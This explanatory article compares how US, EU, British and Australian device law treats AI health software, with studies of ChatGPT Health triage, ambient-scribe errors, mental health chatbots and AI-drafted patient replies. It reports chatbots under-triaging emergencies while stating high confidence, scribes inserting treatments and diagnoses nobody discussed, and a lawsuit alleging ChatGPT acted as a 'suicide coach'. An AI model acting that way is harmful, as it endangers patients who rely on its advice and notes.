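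An ambient scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. In the EU, a plain speech-to-text system isn't a medical device, and Khan and Saeed conclude the same about a documentation assistant that writes notes and referral letters from information a clinician provides. This isn't fully settled, because software that creates or modifies medical information can be a device if it does so for a medical purpose.

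British authorities have been stricter about summaries. In April 2025, NHS England published guidance on ambient scribes. NHS England considered a scribe unlikely to be a device if it only produces a transcript that a qualified user can easily review, but expected a scribe that uses generative AI to summarize the conversation to qualify as a device. That June, it warned health care providers that noncompliant scribes were widely used.

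Unlike a transcript, a summary requires a person or software to decide what to leave out. If a patient mentions chest pain while talking about a sore knee, a transcript will normally include both, but a summary might include only the knee. The doctor can correct the summary only if they remember that the patient mentioned chest pain.

Software that counts as a medical device may still get little scrutiny. NHS England asked for at least class I status, but in Great Britain the maker of class I software generally declares its own compliance and registers with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Britain's device regulations date from 2002 and, as of 2025, had no equivalent of Rule 11. In September 2025 the MHRA launched a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care, with recommendations planned for 2026.

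Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) focuses on whether a scribe adds clinical content. Under its 2025 guidance, a scribe that only transcribes or translates a conversation isn't a device. It becomes one if it analyzes or interprets the conversation, for example by suggesting a diagnosis or treatment that the clinician never mentioned. An ordinary summary falls between the two, although the TGA's example suggests it is mainly concerned about new advice. The TGA also warned in 2025 that some scribes had gained such features, and that companies need its approval to supply those scribes.

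Since February 2021, Australia has excluded many general health and wellness software products for consumers from device law, provided they aren't for uses such as diagnosing or treating a serious condition. Clinical decision support software remains a device, but it doesn't need an entry in the Australian Register of Therapeutic Goods if it makes recommendations to a health professional, doesn't process medical images or signals, and doesn't replace the professional's judgment. The supplier must still notify the TGA, meet basic safety and performance requirements, and report adverse events.

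### Four products in four systems

Suppose a company builds four products on one general-purpose model. Its sleep coach suggests bedtimes and never mentions disease. Its ambient scribe summarizes a consultation without adding advice, and the doctor checks the summary. Its guideline assistant takes a patient's details from a doctor and lists treatment options, with links to the relevant guidelines. Its symptom checker tells members of the public what might be causing their symptoms and how soon to seek care.

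These are the most likely results, using the British and Australian positions from 2025:

| Product | United States | European Union | Great Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep coach | Not a device | Not a device | Not a device | Not a device |
| Ambient scribe | Probably not a device | Probably not a device | Probably a device, at least class I | Probably not a device |
| Guideline assistant | Not a device if it meets the four criteria | Device, class IIa or above | Probably a device | Device, but exempt from registration if it meets the conditions |
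| Symptom checker | Device, though FDA may not enforce the rules | Device, class IIa or above | Device, possibly only class I | Device that needs registration |

All four systems treat the sleep coach the same way. It has no medical purpose unless the company claims one, for example by advertising it as a way to detect sleep apnea.

American law and NHS England disagree about the scribe because they describe summarizing differently. American law treats it as administrative support. NHS England looked at how much the software processes the information and concluded that generative summarizing goes well beyond transcription. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither shows how often a summary omits something important.

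Jurisdictions differ most on the guideline assistant. The United States and Australia both give weight to the doctor's role, but Australia keeps some obligations in place in case that safeguard fails. The EU counts the assistant as a device regardless of the doctor's review, and only then considers whether it informs or drives a decision. Britain also tends to treat software as a device when it applies automated reasoning to a patient's data.

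A doctor can move the assistant across the EU's boundary mid-conversation by adding details about a patient. Asking what the guidelines recommend for high blood pressure is like consulting a reference book, but adding "for a 61-year-old smoker with these kidney results" turns the answer into a recommendation for an individual patient.

All four systems treat the symptom checker as a device, but they don't scrutinize it equally. The FDA has a policy of not enforcing device rules against some software that uses a checklist of symptoms to suggest possible conditions and when to see a doctor. Khan and Saeed put a symptom and triage assistant in EU class IIb, so a notified body would have to assess it. But Freyer and colleagues found that the blood-pressure app with an "AI Doctor" had reached the top 50 free health and fitness apps in the EU's five largest countries without approval as a device.

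### Can regulators sort tasks by their stakes in advance?

This comparison gives some support to the first premise of task scoping, that people can recognize a task's stakes before anyone performs it. Four regulatory systems with different laws all put the sleep coach on one side of the line and the symptom checker on the other. That much agreement would be surprising if the premise were false.

The premise could still be true even though regulators disagree about the other two products. They could agree that a wrong treatment recommendation is dangerous and still differ about whether a doctor will catch it. That seems to explain most of the difference between the American and European approaches to the guideline assistant. The scribe is harder to reconcile with the premise, because the authorities disagree about whether its task is clerical or clinical. Unless they are willing to accept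 different levels of risk, at least one of them must be misjudging how much oversight summarizing needs.

A more basic problem with using these legal categories to measure stakes is that the EU doesn't consider potential harm when deciding whether software is a device, and the American administrative exclusion has no condition about harm either. A product usually falls outside device law because it has no medical purpose, and nobody has necessarily checked that its mistakes would be minor.

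General-purpose models also make it harder to sort tasks by risk in advance. Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, imagine a tool for referring patients aged 40 to 85 with suspected lung cancer. One doctor asks it to look for cancer in an X-ray, as its maker intended, while another asks it to rule out a lung abscess. The second request is a new use with different risks, even though the maker hasn't changed the product or its label.

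European law classifies a broad product under the strictest rule that fits its intended purpose. A symptom checker meant for everything from colds to heart attacks should therefore be in the class that heart attacks require. Its maker could seek a lower class by declaring that the product is only for colds, but a user with chest pain could still enter that symptom and get an answer.

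## How have wellness products come to give medical advice?

Regulators agree about the sleep coach because it never mentions disease. Real wellness products have moved closer to medicine. Some wearables now report measurements that doctors use to diagnose disease. Chatbots presented as health information tools answer questions about symptoms, including whether someone needs to go to the hospital.

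### WHOOP's blood pressure feature

WHOOP sells a wristband that tracks sleep, heart rate and recovery from exercise. The FDA considered it a general wellness product until May 2025, according to The Boston Globe's *Whoop fights FDA over regulation of blood pressure tool* (2025). That month, the company added Blood Pressure Insights, which gave users a daily blood pressure estimate based on their heart rate and blood flow patterns during sleep.

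FDA officials met with WHOOP twice in May, and the company argued in a June 2 letter that its blood pressure feature wasn't a device. FDA's *Warning Letter* (2025), dated July 14, accused WHOOP of selling a device without authorization. FDA argued that blood pressure is "inherently associated" with the diagnosis of high and low blood pressure, so a product that estimates it is intended for diagnosis even if the maker never claims this. The agency had already cleared other blood pressure monitors whose labels didn't mention diagnosing hypertension, and it thought WHOOP's feature had the same intended use.

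The agency also relied on the product's design and marketing. WHOOP displayed each estimate on a green, yellow and orange gauge, and its website listed the feature as an example of "medical-grade health & performance insights." FDA was unpersuaded by WHOOP's disclaimers and had evidence that people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension. The argument for task scoping assumes that users stay within a product's task, and FDA was in effect rejecting that premise.

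In the letter, FDA also explains how a wellness feature could seriously harm someone. A person with hypertension might be reassured by falsely low readings from the wristband, and their doctor might dismiss a high reading as white coat hypertension, a temporary rise caused by the stress of a medical visit. Hypertension often has no symptoms, so the person might go untreated until they have a stroke or heart attack. FDA concluded that estimating blood pressure "is not a low-risk function."

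WHOOP formally rejected FDA's position on August 4 and kept offering the feature. In a public statement, *We Stand By Our Blood Pressure Insights Feature*, the company said the feature was a wellness tool that fell under the Cures Act's healthy-lifestyle exclusion, and that users were clearly told not to base medical decisions on it.

*WHOOP, There It Is*, by the medical technology consultant Karow (2026), argues that both sides had weak arguments. If any measurement that can help diagnose a disease makes a product a device, bathroom scales should be devices, because weight is associated with obesity. FDA also didn't indicate how many people were using the feature for hypertension. But WHOOP's users had to calibrate the feature with a blood pressure cuff, which is a medical device. The company also sold it in its highest subscription tier alongside features that FDA had cleared, so customers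 could easily have concluded that it was a medical feature too.

FDA dropped the "inherently associated" argument in its January 2026 wellness guidance, which allows blood pressure estimates for wellness uses under the conditions described earlier. Gonzalez and Newberger wrote that the new language "guts" the warning letter. They had thought FDA's position in the letter was shaky, but they also described the new policy as a swing in the opposite direction.

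WHOOP made changes too. It dropped the "medical-grade" claim, and a spokesperson told MedTech Dive that it had adjusted the gauge's boundaries so that users wouldn't think it was classifying their blood pressure clinically. FDA closed the case on June 17, 2026. Its *Closeout Letter* (2026) says only that the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for the feature "as modified," and that this applies to no other WHOOP product or future modification. FDA did not concede that the feature was never a device.

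These changes do little about the danger FDA had described. A falsely low reading reassures a user just as much on a gauge with different boundaries. The requirement that clinical-looking values be valid is more useful, although manufacturers can do the testing themselves. FDA went from calling this function too risky for its wellness policy to accepting it, yet the consequences of a wrong reading were the same in January as in July. This is a problem for the premise that regulators can sort tasks by their stakes in advance.

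There is still a reasonable case for the new policy. Apple, Garmin and Google have long sold watches with unregulated heart rate monitors, but Gonzalez and Newberger reported that when smaller companies asked FDA about similar products, the agency told them they were making devices. The new policy treats large and small companies more equally. It also lets people see information about their own bodies, and a person who sees a worrying number may get a proper test they would otherwise have put off.

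### ChatGPT Health

WHOOP's feature mostly gives users a number, while a chatbot can also tell them what the number means and what to do about it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space for health conversations within ChatGPT, on January 7, 2026, the day after FDA issued its new guidance. OpenAI first offered it to a small group of users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and released it more widely in the United States in July.

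Users of ChatGPT Health can connect their medical records, lab results from a company called Function, and data from apps such as Apple Health and MyFitnessPal. They can also upload photos and files. The chatbot uses this information in its answers, so a user can ask how their cholesterol is changing or request a summary of their latest blood tests. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes the product as support for medical care that is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment."

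In the same announcement, OpenAI said more than 260 physicians had helped develop the product over two years. Their feedback shaped, among other things, how urgently it encourages people to follow up with a clinician. Deciding how soon someone needs care is triage, which is a clinical task. OpenAI had a good reason to work on it, because a chatbot asked about chest pain has to respond somehow, and even "see a doctor" is advice about the level of care someone needs. A statement of intended use can't prevent people from asking, so the developer has to either train the model to triage well or make it refuse, and a refusal could delay care.

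OpenAI estimated that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. Many of these questions are presumably about diet or exercise, but *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites evidence that many people want help with medical decisions. In a 2026 poll by the health research organization KFF, 32% of American adults said they had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a health care provider. A separate study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot found that nearly one in five involved someone's symptoms or a medical condition. Questions about personal symptoms were more common in the evening and at night, when most doctors' offices are closed.

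FDA has shown little interest in policing this kind of use. Commissioner Makary said of products that simply provide information, such as ChatGPT and Google, "we're not going to outrun that lion" (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026). He didn't want to shut a product down over one inaccurate result, but he did want to guard against major safety concerns. A later section discusses whether chatbots like these already meet the legal definition of a device.

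### Fewer warnings in the answers

Users are more likely to notice a warning in an answer than a statement of the product's limits in a company announcement. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often models give such warnings. The study tested language models from several companies on 500 medical questions, and models that can interpret images on 1,500 medical images. It counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if the model indicated that it wasn't qualified to give medical advice. Telling the user to see a doctor wasn't enough.

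The share of AI answers to medical questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. For answers about medical images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

This doesn't show that the answers became more dangerous, because the models also became more accurate over the same period and people may ignore a warning they see every time. But if a product relies on its stated purpose for safety, its users need to know that purpose. FDA considered even WHOOP's in-app disclaimers ineffective, and most chatbot answers in the 2025 tests had no disclaimer.

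### A test of ChatGPT Health in emergencies

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) published the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health in *Nature Medicine* on February 23, less than seven weeks after the launch. They wrote 60 vignettes (short patient descriptions) covering 21 medical specialties. Three physicians used guidelines from 56 medical societies to decide how urgently each patient needed care. The four possible answers were to stay at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

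The researchers then tested each vignette under 16 conditions, keeping the illness the same, for a total of 960 responses. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the conditions varied details such as the patient's race and gender, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient lacked insurance or transportation.

ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, advising patients to seek care less urgently than their condition required. In one asthma case, it identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised the patient to wait. It also over-triaged about 65% of the non-urgent cases. It didn't send any of those patients to the emergency room, according to Healthcare Brew (2026), but it told them to do things like schedule a doctor's appointment when they only needed to rest at home. It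 performed well on the semi-urgent and urgent cases in between, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

The study also tested a ChatGPT Health safeguard, a banner that is supposed to show a crisis line number when a user may be at risk of suicide. The banner appeared for only four of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. It appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when the person described how they would harm themselves, which is a sign of greater danger.

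OpenAI objected to the study's method. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection" of the product's "performance in real-world scenarios." According to Medical Economics, the company argued that people use the product in longer conversations, where they can answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of users had access to it so far.

### What the 52% figure measures

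Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed criticism in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, after examining the data that the original researchers had released. Only four of the 60 vignettes had the emergency department as the only correct answer. Two described worsening asthma and two diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. Each vignette had 16 versions, so the 52% is 33 of the 64 responses to these four vignettes.

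Of those 33 under-triage errors, 28 came from the 32 responses about asthma and five from the 32 about ketoacidosis. ChatGPT Health correctly sent patients with strokes and severe allergic reactions to the emergency room, but the 52% doesn't include those cases. That figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often the product misses emergencies in general.

The asthma responses may not all have been wrong. A physician who reviewed the cases for Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't agree that the emergency department was the only defensible choice for a patient who could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler. That is one doctor's opinion against three, but it shows clinicians can disagree about the standard.

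Fraile Navarro and colleagues also objected to the test's format. The original instructions made ChatGPT Health choose one of four letters and prohibited it from asking questions first. To see how much this mattered, they gave the same 60 cases to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in four formats. These were the results for the four emergency vignettes:

| How the case was described | How the model answered | Emergencies under-triaged |
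|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Chose a letter | 17% |
| Original wording | In its own words | 35% |
| A patient's wording | In its own words | 50% |
| A patient's wording | Chose a letter | 21% |

The models did worst in the format closest to ordinary use. But when they answered a patient's message in their own words, every answer counted as under-triage still recommended care within 24 to 48 hours. Many told the patient to be seen that day and to go to the emergency department if, for example, their blood sugar was high. A scoring system with four letters can't represent this advice well, and the graders put it in the less urgent category.

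An earlier experiment by the same group had found the opposite. On an asthma case the group had written, three models were right at most 24% of the time when they had to choose a letter, and always right when they could answer freely. The answer format clearly affects the results, but not in a consistent direction.

This criticism undermines the 52% figure but doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test that product, which wasn't available where they worked, and they don't claim to have shown that the models' advice is clinically safe. Their study also doesn't explain the problem with the crisis banner.

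### Later models and longer conversations

Newer models make fewer serious errors in some tests. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on questions about breathing problems, with 150 responses from each. Among the 50 responses to high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged four, Gemini 3.5 Flash eight and Grok 4.1 eleven. The results show that the choice of model matters, even though device law might treat all three the same way. They can't show how much the technology has improved, because the cases differ from the Mount Sinai vignettes.

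The models also almost always gave advice. ChatGPT-5.5 made an explicit recommendation about care in all but two of its 150 responses, and even Grok 4.1 did so in all but six. Making such recommendations is a clinical task, but these general-purpose chatbots have no clearance as medical devices.

OpenAI's defense is that ChatGPT Health can ask questions before it gives advice. CARE-Bench tested whether models do this. Hua and colleagues wrote 500 cases in which the patient reveals information in stages, such as mentioning dizziness first and other symptoms later. At each stage, the right response was either to ask for more information or to recommend self-care, a non-urgent visit or urgent care. They tested 11 models on 269 of these stages.

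The models scored between 46.9 and 63.4 out of 100 when given a short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on what to do, on a measure that weights the four responses equally. When they should have asked for more information, they did so only 33.5% of the time. Usually they recommended some kind of care too early.

One example shows why this is hard to score and hard to use. When a user wrote only that they felt dizzy and wanted to know what to do, ChatGPT-5.5 advised sitting down, listed more than a dozen signs that would justify calling 911, described common causes, and ended with several questions. All of this was relevant, but a dizzy person might not read far enough to reach the questions.

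### What happens when the public uses a chatbot

Tests with vignettes leave out the person who has to describe the problem and decide what to do. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial led by the University of Oxford, included that person. The trial used ten medical scenarios and had 1,298 participants in the United Kingdom, as described in The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*. Participants had to identify what might be wrong and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

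When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure.

Much of the model's medical knowledge didn't reach the people using it. Andrew Bean told Riddle (2026), in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, that people don't know what to tell the model, whereas doctors learn to ask about symptoms a patient might not think to mention. In one scenario, a participant described "the worst headache I've ever had" and was told to go to the emergency room. Another participant described the same life-threatening condition less dramatically and was told to take aspirin and stay home.

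This makes OpenAI's point about longer conversations less reassuring, because participants in the trial could have them. OpenAI responded that the study used an older version of ChatGPT and that it has since addressed some of the problems. That is plausible, since a model that asks better questions could get more information from the same person. The participants were also imagining an illness, and someone actually in pain might describe it differently. Still, the trial shows that a model's score when tested alone can greatly overestimate how much it helps the public.

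People in this trial often failed to benefit from the model's ability to answer medical questions. So if a developer expects a wellness chatbot to get medical questions outside its task, relying on that ability may not be enough to keep users safe.

### Mental health chatbots

Wellness and treatment are especially hard to separate in mental health. People who are depressed or suicidal will use chatbots sold as wellness products for stress or for living well with anxiety, and a supportive conversation about stress can look much like therapy.

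General-purpose chatbots have the same problem on a larger scale. An estimated 560,000 ChatGPT users a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Medical Economics. Healthcare Brew reported on a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach."

Companies also have a commercial reason to keep their products in the wellness category. Woebot, an early therapy chatbot that used mostly scripted replies, shut down its app in June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news outlet STAT that the shutdown was largely due to the cost and difficulty of meeting FDA's requirements. A competitor that calls its chatbot a wellness product can avoid most of that cost, even if its users want the same kind of help.

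FDA's digital health advisory committee met on November 6, 2025, to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. FDA had not authorized any. The agency asked the committee to consider a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor would prescribe to an adult with major depression, and then variations such as selling it without a prescription or offering it to children. The meeting covered products intended to treat a disease, so a company that sells a similar chatbot for stress could argue that the discussion doesn't apply to its product.

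There is some evidence that these chatbots can recognize a crisis. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested 15 chatbots on 112 cases. Of more than 1,600 responses to cases of all levels of urgency, 23 under-triaged an emergency. However, the messages had a median length of 564 words, so the chatbots had far more information than most people would type during a crisis. The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 errors and in nearly all other cases, so a user couldn't identify a mistake from the stated confidence.

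Chatbots can also help people feel better. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested a chatbot called Therabot on 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Those who used it for four weeks improved more than those on a waiting list. But Therabot had two safeguards that a wellness app doesn't need to have: researchers built it specifically for treatment, and staff monitored its conversations so they could step in if something went wrong.

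### The benefits of asking

Many doctors want patients to use general-purpose chatbots despite these problems. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, told Riddle that the chatbots' advice is "substantially better than nothing" and better than what most people would get from a relative. That may be the right comparison for someone who can't afford a doctor or get an appointment. Riddle also reported that doctors who study AI could point to cases where a chatbot had given lifesaving advice.

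At an event hosted by OpenAI, one of its executives described relying on ChatGPT during treatment for breast cancer. The executive has an obvious interest in the product's success, but the account is believable, and OpenAI's figures suggest that a very large number of people find such answers useful enough to keep asking. Stories like these can't show how often the advice helps or harms, and the Oxford trial found no advantage over its control group.

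Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor who studies AI at Harvard Medical School, told Riddle that a good time to use a chatbot is just before or after seeing a doctor, and he discourages people from using one to triage emergencies. His advice is close to OpenAI's stated purpose for ChatGPT Health, but it is hard to follow in practice. While preparing for an appointment, a user might ask what a blood test result means, and then ask whether the appointment can wait until next month.

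## How has administrative software come to affect patients' care?

Administrative software affects care when someone uses its output to make decisions about a patient, usually without the patient seeing the software. For example, a note drafted by an ambient scribe becomes clinical information when the next doctor reads it before prescribing. Other programs draft replies to patients' messages, estimate how long someone will need a nursing facility, or rank people for extra help.

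*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes errors in notes drafted by an AI scribe that 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, tried in July and August 2024. One draft left out a patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change in medication. Another added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not proposed. A third wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. If the doctor had signed that last note without correcting it, a pharmacist, a specialist and an insurer who were not at the visit might all have relied on it later.

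A scribe can also pass on someone else's mistake. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated visits in which human interpreters made 20 errors. One scribe repeated 11 of the errors in its notes and the other repeated 12. Of the ten errors in interpreting what the patient said, one scribe repeated eight and the other repeated all ten. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language is unlikely to spot these errors during review, because the note matches what the doctor heard.

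### What ambient scribes do for doctors

Doctors have good reason to want this software. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* cites a finding that 75% of providers think the electronic medical record contributes to their burnout. Three randomized trials published or presented since late 2025 tested whether scribes help.

| Trial | Clinicians | Comparison | Time spent on notes | Burnout |
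|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) | 238 | Two scribes (Nabla and Microsoft's DAX Copilot) against usual practice | 9.5% less with Nabla, no clear change with DAX | Scores improved with both |
| University of Wisconsin | 66 | One scribe (Abridge), which clinicians received at staggered dates | About 20 minutes a day less | Work exhaustion fell |
| Duke University | 160 | Two unnamed scribes, with each clinician trying both | One saved about 3 minutes a day more than the other | Scores improved with both |

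Physicians in the UCLA trial described in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac and colleagues, 2025) used their assigned scribe in only about a third of visits, so the averages probably understate what a regular user would gain. The trial's burnout results were secondary findings that the researchers wanted larger trials to confirm. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that the share of Wisconsin clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026) describes a Duke trial that had no group without a scribe, so it is better evidence about which product to buy than about whether to buy one.

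The time savings are small. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* describes a much larger, non-randomized study that compared more than 1,800 clinicians who used scribes with 6,770 who didn't. The users spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation and saw half a patient more per week. They did no less work on records outside office hours, and the Duke trial found the same. A meta-analysis, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, rated the evidence for time savings as low certainty. It also noted that two products, Abridge and DAX Copilot, dominate the research.

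Sixteen minutes a day probably can't explain the drop in burnout, as the larger study's senior author pointed out. Interviews in Wisconsin suggest another reason. Clinicians said they could pay more attention to the patient and had less to keep in their heads, and patients described them as more present. The sample was small (ten clinicians and 20 patients), but this is a benefit to patients that counting errors in notes would miss.

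None of these trials was designed to measure whether mistakes in notes hurt anyone. Lukac and colleagues came closest, and the physicians in their trial reported one mild adverse event and said, on a five-point scale, that they "occasionally" noticed clinically significant inaccuracies.

### Omissions and invented content

Taylor and colleagues have better figures on the mistakes themselves. The Davis physicians used the scribe for 7,545 notes and graded 356 of the drafts:

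| Problem | Drafts with the problem (of 356) | Drafts where it risked serious harm if left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted something the doctor would have included | 64 (18%) | 7 (2%) |
| Invented something nobody had discussed | 41 (11.5%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| Misattributed or wrongly included something from the visit | 33 (9.3%) | 5 (1.4%) |
| Might lead to unfair treatment of a vulnerable group | 4 (1.1%) | 2 (0.6%) |

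About two-thirds of the 356 drafts had no problems, and some had more than one. Nineteen (5.3%) contained an error that the doctor thought could cause serious harm.

These numbers could be too low, because the doctors graded drafts of their own visits from memory, usually a few hours later. A doctor who had forgotten that the patient mentioned fatigue would not have noticed that the draft left it out. The numbers could also be too high for today's products, since the software dates from summer 2024. The doctors were volunteers, and most graded fewer drafts than the researchers had asked for.

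Other researchers count errors by sentence, which makes the rates look much lower. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes. They found invented content in 1.47% of sentences and an omission rate of 3.45%. They judged 44% of the inventions significant, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment. If each note had 20 sentences and errors fell on them independently, about a quarter of notes would contain an invention, and about one in eight would contain a significant one. So 1.47% per sentence isn't obviously better than the 11.5% per note at Davis.

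A low error rate can also include serious mistakes. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe with visual and audio input got 46 of 2,160 data points (2%) wrong in simulated medication histories. Nine of the errors were wrong dates of birth, which a clinic would probably notice. In another, the scribe recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies.

A hospital buying a summarizing tool may have only the seller's figures to judge it by. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarized hospital patients' conditions and treatment for staff, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. At least four large Texas hospitals were using the product. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated and alleged that the company's accuracy figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived those hospitals. Pieces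 maintained that its figures were right, and in September 2024 it settled without a fine or an admission of wrongdoing. Under the settlement, Pieces must either explain what any accuracy measure in its marketing means and how it calculated the number, or have an independent auditor substantiate it. It must also warn customers about potentially harmful uses.

The attorney general brought this case under Texas consumer protection law. That law covers a company's claims about its product, so he would have had much weaker grounds against a competitor that advertised no accuracy figure. If the FDA had reviewed the software as a device, the company would have had to support its performance claims before selling it.

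### From the note to the bill

American doctors bill office visits at different levels, and the doctor's note has to justify the level billed. A scribe that records everything the doctor considered can therefore support a higher bill for the same visit.

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* examined coding at six large health systems that had publicly adopted scribes. According to HLTH (2026), the share of visits billed at the two highest levels rose between 2018 and 2024 by 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 points for established patients. Blue Health Intelligence, a data company that works with the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers, put the cost of AI-enabled hospital coding at $2.3 billion over three years, as reported in HFMA's *Payer study* (2026). About $663 million of that was inpatient spending,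 according to TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*, and the rest was outpatient.

Hospitals dispute the interpretation. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes part of the shift to new coding guidelines and points out that people still validate the codes. The guidelines are a serious problem for the Trilliant figures in particular, because the rules for coding office visits changed in 2021, in the middle of the period, and few doctors had scribes for most of it. Insurers have an obvious interest in the $2.3 billion estimate, as hospitals do in the reply.

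There is independent evidence that scribes improve coding. Afshar and Baumann had professional coders compare the diagnoses in 6,110 Wisconsin notes with those on the final bills. On a ten-point scale of agreement, notes drafted with the scribe averaged 6.87 and notes written by people averaged 5.94. But this score doesn't measure whether the note accurately describes the visit. If a scribe invented a diagnosis and the clinic billed for it, the note and the bill would still agree.

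The most direct effect on patients is a larger bill for the same care, at least for those who pay part of it. Insurers and health systems also use old claims to predict who will need care, so a wrong diagnosis in a draft can end up in a claim and then in another program's estimate of what the patient needs.

### Drafted replies to patients

Hospitals also use language models to draft replies to patients' messages in online portals. A doctor or nurse is supposed to read and edit each draft before sending it. Much of this mail is clerical, such as requests to move an appointment, but reports of new chest pain arrive in the same inbox.

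In *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (The Lancet Digital Health, 2024), Chen, Guevara and colleagues had GPT-4 draft replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients, and six radiation oncologists evaluated the drafts. In 58% of 156 evaluations, the oncologist would have sent the draft as it was. In 11 evaluations (7.1%), the draft risked severe harm if sent unedited, and in one (0.6%) it risked death. Most of the dangerous drafts misjudged how urgent the problem was, a mistake researchers also worry about in health chatbots.

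When the oncologists answered messages without help, their replies had a median length of 34 words, compared with 160 when they edited a draft. The edited replies were also closer in content to GPT-4's drafts than to what the doctors wrote by themselves. The drafts may have reminded busy doctors of useful advice, or the model may have been making some of the clinical decisions, with the doctors approving them.

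GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current models would probably write fewer dangerous drafts. It is less clear whether doctors have become better at catching the ones that remain. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians a simulated inbox in which four of the AI drafts contained errors. The physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors on average and sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

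In ordinary clinics, staff often ignore AI-drafted replies to patients. When Stanford tried them, clinicians used about 20% of the available drafts (Garcia et al., *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, 2024). The drafts saved no measurable time, though clinicians felt less burdened. Low use provides some protection because an unused draft can't hurt a patient, but that protection will shrink if better drafts lead clinicians to use more of them.

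### nH Predict and the end of coverage

Insurers decide whether to pay for care, and for many patients that decision determines whether they get it. Congress classed some of this work as administrative in the section 520(o) exclusion, which includes "determination of health benefit eligibility" and analyzing past claims to predict future use of care.

The best-known dispute concerns nH Predict, a program from naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary. It compares a patient in a skilled nursing facility with similar past patients. Its estimates include how long the patient will stay and how much function the patient will regain. The patients in the lawsuit over it had Medicare Advantage, in which a private insurer provides the benefits of the government's Medicare program.

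Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*). His estate and other patients sued in November 2023, alleging that the company used nH Predict software in place of doctors to deny coverage.

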